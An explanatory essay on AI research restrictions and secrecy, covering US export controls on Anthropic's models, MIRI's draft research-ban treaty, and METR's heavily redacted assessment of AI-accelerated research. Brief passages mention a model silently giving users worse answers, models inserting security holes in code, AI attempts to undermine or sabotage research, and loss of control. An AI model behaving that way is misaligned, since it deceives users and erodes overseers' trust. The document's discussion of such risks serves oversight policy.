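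*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known American use of export control powers of this kind. The order relied on the concept of a "deemed export", which treats sharing a controlled technology with a foreigner as exporting it, even if both people are in the same American office. To obey such an order without shutting down, a company has to know every user's nationality, but a billing address or an internet connection only suggests where someone is.

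The controls lasted 18 days. In late June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions entirely. Fable 5 was due to return worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. For now, nobody needs a licence to export the models, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the Commerce Secretary as saying that this includes deemed exports.

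Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Its complaint about the order resembled the one its own customers had made about Anthropic that week, since both objected to restrictions whose grounds they could not check. The order was also far broader than Anthropic's limit, which had affected a few requests in every 10,000. It cut off every user of Fable 5, including researchers, over a problem that Anthropic considered minor.

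### A legal ban on research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction, has proposed the strictest form of restriction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²².

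A cap on training would not be enough, because better methods get more out of the same compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The strict limit is 100 times the lower one, so after

log 100 / log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

a training run too small to need approval could produce a model as capable as the largest one allowed today. One good idea could bring that date closer. By the same estimates, the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is worth about 1.8 years of normal progress.

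Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable, or dramatically cheaper to develop
- ways to train models outside monitored facilities, for example on computers scattered across many places
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. An international body would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which could continue under monitoring, and "banned" work. Countries would have to stop anyone within their borders from doing banned research, and could not fund, teach or publish it.

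Article IX covers enforcement. Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, penalised violations and gave people a secure way to report forbidden discoveries made by accident. The United States and China would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest banned research.

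Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people do the most important work. They counted 2,708 contributors to six leading models and estimated that the top companies together have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge.

There are precedents for parts of the plan. Under the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person works for a private company. It is still unclear whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, and the Supreme Court might have decided the question if the government had not dropped the case. American arms export rules also restricted cryptography until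 1996. Biologists agreed voluntarily in 1975 not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with DNA. None of these involved a field as large and commercially important as AI.

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that many details are unsettled. The body in charge would have to keep revising which research is restricted, and checking compliance would be "a complex and sensitive undertaking". A few people working on an unusual approach with ordinary computers might escape notice. There is also currently no political will for the agreement.

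Even the scope is unclear. An earlier draft, *Article VIII* on the If Anyone Builds It website, covered any improvement to the capability or efficiency of frontier models, and all research into AI approaches other than machine learning. The later text covers only significant or dramatic improvements, but its commentary says that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more capable or cheaper to train. The commentary is more realistic about what a halt would take. Twelve improvements that each make training 10% more efficient add up to a factor of

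1.1¹² ≈ 3.1

which is about a year of normal progress, although none of the twelve is dramatic.

The plan is also dated in one important way. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing AI systems could contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that once AI could do a large part of AI research, governments would have to control how people ran models as well as how they trained them, which would be more intrusive. Interviewing a few thousand researchers would not reveal what their AI agents were working on. METR's finding that AI probably caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration suggests that AI is now much closer to doing a large part of the research.

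### Objections to secrecy and objections to any limit

Those who protested in June objected both to the limit itself and to its being hidden. Making a restriction visible addresses only some of these objections, while extending it to everyone, as MIRI proposes, addresses others.

| Objection | If the limit is visible | If a ban covers everyone |
|---|---|---|
| It concentrates power | Remains | Power shifts from companies to governments |
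| The company still uses its own model | Remains | Answered |
| Science needs access and replication | Partly answered | Much stronger |
| Outsiders find faults | Partly answered | Remains for banned research |
| Rivals abroad will not comply | Remains | Answered only if enforcement works |
| Nobody can draw the line | Mistakes are easier to notice | Mistakes cost more |

### Power

Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist and co-founder of the software company Databricks, takes the dangers of AI seriously but thinks that restricting access creates another danger, because a few private companies would decide who can work on the most advanced AI and what research they can do. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he writes that the trouble with the Fable 5 policy was that Anthropic "assumed the decision was theirs to make". This objection would still apply if Anthropic had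 made a better decision or a visible one.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns of everyone else's dependence on these companies. Businesses and public agencies would have to rent an essential technology that they could not inspect or adapt. The export controls showed that a government can exploit the same dependence. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch", and the Stimson Center suggests that other countries may turn to Chinese AI to avoid it. The Center also notes that the order followed a public dispute between the government and Anthropic over military use of Claude, which makes it harder to tell whether safety was the only motive.

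The usual reply is that secrecy is not the main cause of the concentration of power. Konwinski himself notes that training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, so a university that knew every method still couldn't build one. He therefore wants a research commons as well as openness, with public and charitable money to give independent scientists large amounts of computing power. That would help with the concentration of power, but it would also add another developer at or near the frontier, which people who worry about a race want to avoid.

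Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. Their ban would also bind the leading companies. But it would give the United States and China the deciding votes, at least at first, and give both governments new powers to monitor researchers. The objection therefore also applies to a ban, with governments in place of companies.

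### The company's own use

Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic was still using its best model for frontier research while stopping others from doing so. He argued that the frontier would therefore keep advancing and the gap between Anthropic and everyone else would grow. He proposed instead that the laboratory with the top model agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else has access to it. He wrote that the frontier would then, "by definition", not advance.

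That last step doesn't follow. Suppose the leader's model scores 162 on a capability index and a rival's scores 158. Using the leader's model, the rival gains two points a month, so it catches up in two months and passes the leader in the third. The rival now has the top model and has to stop using it, while the former leader can use both models. The frontier has moved, and it will move again when the former leader retakes first place. Howard's rule might slow progress, but it would also produce a very close race and give the leader less reason to release its best model.

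His criticism is stronger than his remedy. Anthropic said it was concerned about the overall pace of AI development, and if METR is right about what caused the company's acceleration, Anthropic's own use of AI adds a good deal to that pace. The policy can still make sense for safety if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and uses a longer lead to slow down at a dangerous moment. But the company has promised to delay development only in narrow circumstances, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. A rule that also bound the leader would reduce the need for that trust, which a visible limit does not do.

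### Access for science

Lambert's objection was partly about secrecy and partly about access. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he argued that a model which becomes less intelligent without notifying the user is itself misaligned. He also asked why Anthropic did not simply send AI research requests to a weaker model, as it did for biology, and Anthropic then did something close to this. On 11 June he credited the company with a quick change that met one of his main concerns, but said it had not fully repaired trust.

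Hidden limits are especially bad for science because they can corrupt results. Suppose a researcher asks Fable 5 to program two training methods and compares them. If the classifier flags only one of the requests, the model writes worse code for that method, and the better method may lose. The researcher publishes the wrong conclusion, and anyone who repeats the work with the same model may get the same wrong answer. With a visible limit, the researcher knows that a different model wrote part of the code and can redo the comparison.

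Visibility does not restore access, though. Scientists who want to check a claim about pretraining have to build a pretraining system, which the limit covers. Anthropic says its classifiers are narrow and should not affect most AI research, so Neyshabur's medical researchers should usually be unaffected, but this depends on how accurate the classifiers are. If 300 requests in a million concern frontier development, and the classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, it will also block about 1,000 harmless requests.

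Anthropic could help by giving vetted academics the full model for AI research, as it does for partners who defend important software. This would probably not satisfy Lambert, who wants models that researchers can modify and control themselves, because approved users would still depend on the company's permission. When a company withholds a paper, outside researchers have no substitute like an older model to fall back on, and they cannot replicate the result until the paper appears.

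### Scrutiny from outside

Konwinski argues that safety comes from correcting errors, not from keeping secrets. Medicine and aviation became safer because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. AI Frontiers adds that access to a model's weights lets auditors look for hidden faults, such as a tendency to insert security holes into the code it writes, before anyone relies on the model.

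The Fable 5 case supports part of this. Anthropic had prepared its policy internally, and outsiders persuaded it within about a day that the policy was a mistake. But they needed only a truthful description of the safeguard, not the weights or training methods. The case is therefore strong evidence for openness about restrictions but much weaker evidence for publishing capability research. DeepMind's reported decision to withhold papers about its models' weaknesses is more worrying in this respect, because outsiders can't object to weaknesses they don't know about.

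Independent testers can provide some of this scrutiny under confidentiality, but when a company redacts the evidence, the public has to rely on the testers' judgement. AI Frontiers, which opposes most limits on open models, would accept a requirement that outsiders evaluate frontier models before release.

It also objects that restrictions rest on speculation, and that nobody should limit a general-purpose technology without confident evidence of serious harm. In August 2025 it could say that the best models gave criminals and terrorists only negligible advantages, but that is now out of date. Anthropic judged in its June 2026 system card that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups develop biological or chemical weapons. The principle is still reasonable for restrictions that a government can lift once better evidence arrives, but it is harder to apply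 to releasing weights, because the evidence may come after people have made copies that nobody can recall.

### Rivals abroad

A restriction in one country does not bind developers in another. The Stimson Center argues that foreign and open models will soon match Mythos whatever the US government does, so the effort would be better spent repairing software faster and strengthening cyber defences. This objection applies to both open and secret limits.

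Scher and colleagues largely agree about unilateral limits. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They conclude that a ban has to be global, while the Stimson Center concludes that governments should prepare for the models to spread. The same facts support both conclusions, and choosing between them depends on whether one thinks defences can keep up and whether a global agreement is possible.

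A limit can slow down even rivals who ignore it if they depend on what it withholds. A Chinese chip designer cannot make Anthropic provide help from Fable 5. But open models now lag by only about three months on general benchmarks, so the designer may soon be able to download a model that is nearly as good and has no such limit.

### Where to draw the line

Critics also doubt that anyone can separate dangerous capability research from the rest. Developers use much of the same software to train medical and general models, and a method that makes a chatbot cheaper to run also makes an AI that does research cheaper to run. MIRI's drafts illustrate the problem. The first would have covered a large part of ordinary computer science, and the later one would allow many small improvements that together matter a great deal.

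Governments enforce rules with vague boundaries. American officials decide case by case what counts as secret nuclear information, and MIRI's treaty would have its research division make similar decisions. Anthropic's list of pretraining software, large-scale training systems and chip design is fairly concrete, because such work usually needs a lot of equipment. A rule based on scale is easier to enforce than one based on ideas, but it would miss a clever method tested on a few chips, and such a method may be the most important discovery.

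The harsher the consequences of a restriction, the more clearly it has to define what it covers. If a classifier flags a researcher's question by mistake, the researcher gets an answer from an older model and can rephrase the question. Under an embargo, a harmless paper comes out six months late. Under a ban, the same mistake could end a scientist's career or lead to prosecution, and many scientists would avoid legal work that looked too similar to what was banned.

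## Secrecy about the measurements themselves

Companies keep secret some of their methods and some of the evidence of how fast their AI is improving. The two overlap, because the most direct evidence that AI is speeding up research describes what the AI did and which improvements resulted. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the clearest example. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

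### What METR could disclose

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could reveal whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. It could also freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

The assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, METR could not describe a large part of what Anthropic had shown it: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how far better methods reduce the compute needed), and the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list, which includes figures on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used in each area of training, forecasts for a future model, and benchmark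 scores for unreleased models. Those scores contributed to the published estimate of the acceleration.

METR could publish some of what Anthropic's staff had told it. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Rivals can't copy much from such details, but readers can see from them that Anthropic's researchers disagree about what caused the speed-up.

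Redactions are common in METR's work, but they usually matter less. In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR left out details of a checklist, some long extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato said on LessWrong that none of these omissions affected the conclusions.

A company can also withhold evidence without redacting anything, which is harder for readers to notice than a blacked-out passage. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic asked METR to comment on. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the report relied substantially on private test suites, internal monitoring and a staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

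### What a reader can infer

Readers can use benchmark scores to partly check METR's conclusions about the pace of progress, and even the public scores show Anthropic speeding up in late 2025. It is much harder to check METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, or its finding that no obvious bottleneck would stop progress from speeding up further, because those judgements depend more on internal data and interviews.

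The value of a conclusion without its grounds depends on how often the reviewer would reach it by mistake. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR would report this 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. After reading METR's conclusion, the reader should believe it with a probability of

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

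If METR would make that mistake only 10% of the time, the answer is 90%. Readers who can't see the evidence can't judge how easy it would be to misread, so they have to guess METR's error rate from its past work and the doubts it reports.

METR disclosed that its team was not unanimous about the doubling, that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger case than it could publish. METR may have one, since it saw much more than its readers can, but its description of the redacted evidence doesn't suggest that any of it was decisive.

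The published evidence may also be a poor basis for overruling METR. Anthropic chose what to remove, so what remains could be slanted even if every piece is accurate, whereas METR formed its conclusions before Anthropic removed anything. But METR's view was incomplete too, because Anthropic could decline individual requests for data, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

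### The case for the redactions

The best argument for the redactions is that without them there might have been no assessment. Anthropic's public report in August was less candid than its private one, but readers now have an outside estimate from people who spent eleven weeks with the company's data. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report.

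This justifies giving Anthropic some right to redact, but it doesn't show that Anthropic needed to remove so much. Outsiders can't judge whether a figure would help a rival without seeing it. METR is better placed to judge, but it reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. It also noted that criticising redactions could jeopardise its future access to companies, so the absence of a complaint doesn't imply approval.

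### Pace and method

A measurement that reveals only the pace of progress should be safer to publish than one that reveals how a company achieved it. Chan and colleagues rate how sensitive their proposed metrics are, which gives a rough way to sort them.

| Sensitivity | Metrics | What a company may want to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Scores on research tests; staff views on how much AI helps | Weak results |
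| Low to moderate | Comparisons of AI with people; oversight tests; misalignment tests; compute efficiency; researchers' use of time | Products that fall short of their marketing, a lag behind rivals, or which work AI is automating |
| Moderate to high | Defects in AI-made work; attempts by AI to undermine research; researchers' numbers and performance | Poor oversight, specific vulnerabilities, salaries or research strategy |
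| High | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Strategy and how the company makes decisions |

Some measurements, such as research test scores, reveal only a company's pace of progress. If a company announces that its model's success rate at replicating papers has risen from 40% to 60%, a rival learns that it may be behind but not how to catch up. The survey of high-stakes decisions can also reveal methods. If it shows that a company moved a quarter of its chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning on an AI system's advice, a rival learns which approach the company considers more promising.

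But the ratings reflect how reluctant companies would be to publish a metric, not how much harm publishing it would do. Defects and sabotage attempts rank high largely because the figures could alarm people or damage confidence in a company's products, which is a reason for the public to want them. A company has good reason to withhold details of a vulnerability until it has fixed the problem, but usually has no good reason to withhold the number of incidents.

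The same metric can reveal either pace or method, depending on the detail. Suppose better methods make a company's training three times as efficient in a year. The total reveals only pace. The company could also break it down into gains from pretraining data, model design and reinforcement learning:

1.1 × 1.1 × 2.48 ≈ 3

A rival that had divided its researchers evenly among the three would now know to move most of them to reinforcement learning.

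This may explain why Chan and colleagues rate compute efficiency as low to moderate while Anthropic removed estimates of algorithmic progress. If those estimates showed where the gains came from, Anthropic's reason for removing them is plausible. Hiding a single yearly total would be much harder to justify. Publishing a total could do some harm by prompting rivals to race harder, but they can already get that information from METR's published doubling.

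### Five options between publication and silence

Companies and governments have several ways to share evidence without publishing all of it.

| Option | Who learns what | Whether anyone has tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewers | Reviewers see the evidence, and the public sees their conclusions | Yes, at several companies |
| Confidential reports to governments | Officials see a company's figures | Partly, through California's law |
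| Industry-wide totals | The public sees a combined figure and no single company's | Apparently not with confidential data on research automation |
| Delayed release | Everyone sees the evidence, but late | For research papers, at Google DeepMind |
| Subpoena | Legislators see the documents, and the public sees what they release | Proposed for Anthropic |

### Outside reviewers

METR has tried this option most thoroughly. For one report, four developers (OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic) let it run tests on their internal models and read the models' reasoning, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could use.

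In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave a METR team roughly the same access as its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company shares it with evaluators who publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

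Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that Anthropic gives six METR researchers employee-level access, including company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. It cannot veto what they publish, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

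These terms are better than those of the November assessment, which let Anthropic redact anything non-public. The right to comment on redactions is especially useful, because people who have seen the evidence can tell readers whether hiding it was reasonable. A lot still depends on how Anthropic interprets the categories. For example, an estimate of algorithmic progress might count as information about architectures if it showed which designs had worked.

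Outside reviewers can catch mistakes that readers could not. METR had access to private material, which let it find the miscounted survey answer in Anthropic's February report, and it then expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Reviewers who get both the full and the redacted text can also check whether a redaction changes the impression a reader gets. METR (2025) received both when it reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

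The obvious danger is a leak. Under its policy, Anthropic already gives unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, so if everyone were equally likely to leak, six more readers would raise the risk by at most 3%. But a reviewer's computers give attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and used a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it regarded both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

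Reviewers may also be too few or too dependent on the companies. Anthropic's standards exclude evaluators who own its shares, but METR still needs the company's permission for access. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes someone at METR who calls such groups "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development. The main constraint may be a shortage of people with the right skills rather than money, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its August 2026 *Updates*.

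In the earlier example, if a second group with the same error rates independently reached METR's conclusion, the reader's confidence would rise from 75% to 90%. The gain would be smaller if both groups relied on the same data and interviews. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, but a second opinion helps most if the reviewers examine the same question. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

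### Confidential reports and industry totals

A government could collect figures from every company and keep them private. In its 2025 advice on the US government's AI Action Plan, METR proposed measuring how far the leading American developers had automated their research. It also suggested preparing to require reports on training runs and deployments above some scale. Chan and colleagues also recommend confidential reporting. Their main candidates for it are AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to undermine research, the distribution of compute, and the capital share.

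California already receives something similar, because SB 53 requires companies to send it summaries of their internal risk assessments. A company could mention in its summary that AI is speeding up research, but the law doesn't set a standard measure of the speedup that officials could use to compare companies.

Officials could act on confidential figures without helping any competitor, if they understood the figures and kept them secure. The public would have to trust the government as well as the company. Companies might worry that officials would use the figures for other purposes. The US government cut off access to Fable 5 with a letter that gave no details, which gives companies some reason to share only what the law requires.

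Industry-wide totals would give the public something it could read. Chan and colleagues note that figures such as compute efficiency become less sensitive when nobody can tell which company they came from. But there are few leading companies, and an average can hide the one that matters most. Suppose three companies have accelerations of 2.0, 1.2 and 1.0. The public sees an average of 1.4 and may conclude that nobody has doubled its pace. The fastest company can work out more than the public can, because it knows its own figure:

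(3 × 1.4 − 2.0) / 2 = 1.1

The company now knows that its rivals have barely sped up. Publishing the highest figure without naming the company behind it would warn the public better, but with so few companies, people could probably guess whose it was.

### Delayed release

Delaying publication works well when evidence loses its value to rivals faster than to the public. Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo on papers follows this logic. But delaying a warning about self-improvement can defeat its purpose. If the pace of progress has doubled, six months bring as much progress as a year did before. Brinsa argues in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that when a model helps build its successor, any oversight has to happen between an internal advance and its disclosure.

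Companies could release older evidence. METR's baseline period ended in October 2025, and competitors only a few months behind have probably matched most of what Anthropic could do then, although they may have used other methods. If the hidden measures go back that far, Anthropic could publish the early ones with little competitive harm. Outsiders could then check the baseline, which is one of the main sources of doubt about the estimate because unusually slow progress in that period would make the later speed-up look too large.

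### Duties to disclose and the proposed subpoena

PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* summarises METR's proposal for telling the public more about the risk of losing control of advanced AI, meaning that people could no longer reliably direct or stop it. Developers would share more about their training and their internal models, including models they never release. To limit leaks, they could share some of this information only with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

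METR acknowledges that disclosure rules could give developers a reason to avoid discovering risks. For example, a company that never surveys how it makes high-stakes decisions has no results to report. A rule would therefore have to require certain measurements, as well as the disclosure of whatever a company measures.

Disclosing procedures would give away less than disclosing results. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, which METR published in January 2025, accepts that transparency sometimes conflicts with security, but asks laboratories to disclose dangerous capabilities and how they will decide whether to scale up. It also asks for much stronger whistleblower protection, so that employees can report a company that breaks its own policy. That would help the public trust a company's promises, but it would not help them check an estimate such as METR's 80%.

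The disclosures required by existing law reveal even less about the pace of research. SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks, but these describe how developers will handle risk, not how fast they are improving. Securities law has arguably produced more disclosure, since Anthropic declared in its prospectus that it had met its acceleration threshold. But the prospectus omitted the redacted evidence, and companies that aren't selling shares to the public don't have to publish one.

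Congress could demand the evidence directly. The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that it subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. A subpoena would legally require the company to hand over documents or testify, whereas a review depends on its goodwill. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony about the Hugging Face attack in September. He could describe what METR had learned but could not give senators Anthropic's internal records.

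Legislators could subpoena the redacted evidence to check whether it supports METR's conclusions and whether Anthropic had good reasons to redact it. They would need technical advisers to understand it, and a leak from a committee could give every developer the details that Anthropic removed. Companies might also write less down if they knew their records could be subpoenaed. If Congress demanded the unredacted assessment from METR instead of seeking Anthropic's own records from Anthropic, other companies might stop giving reviewers access.
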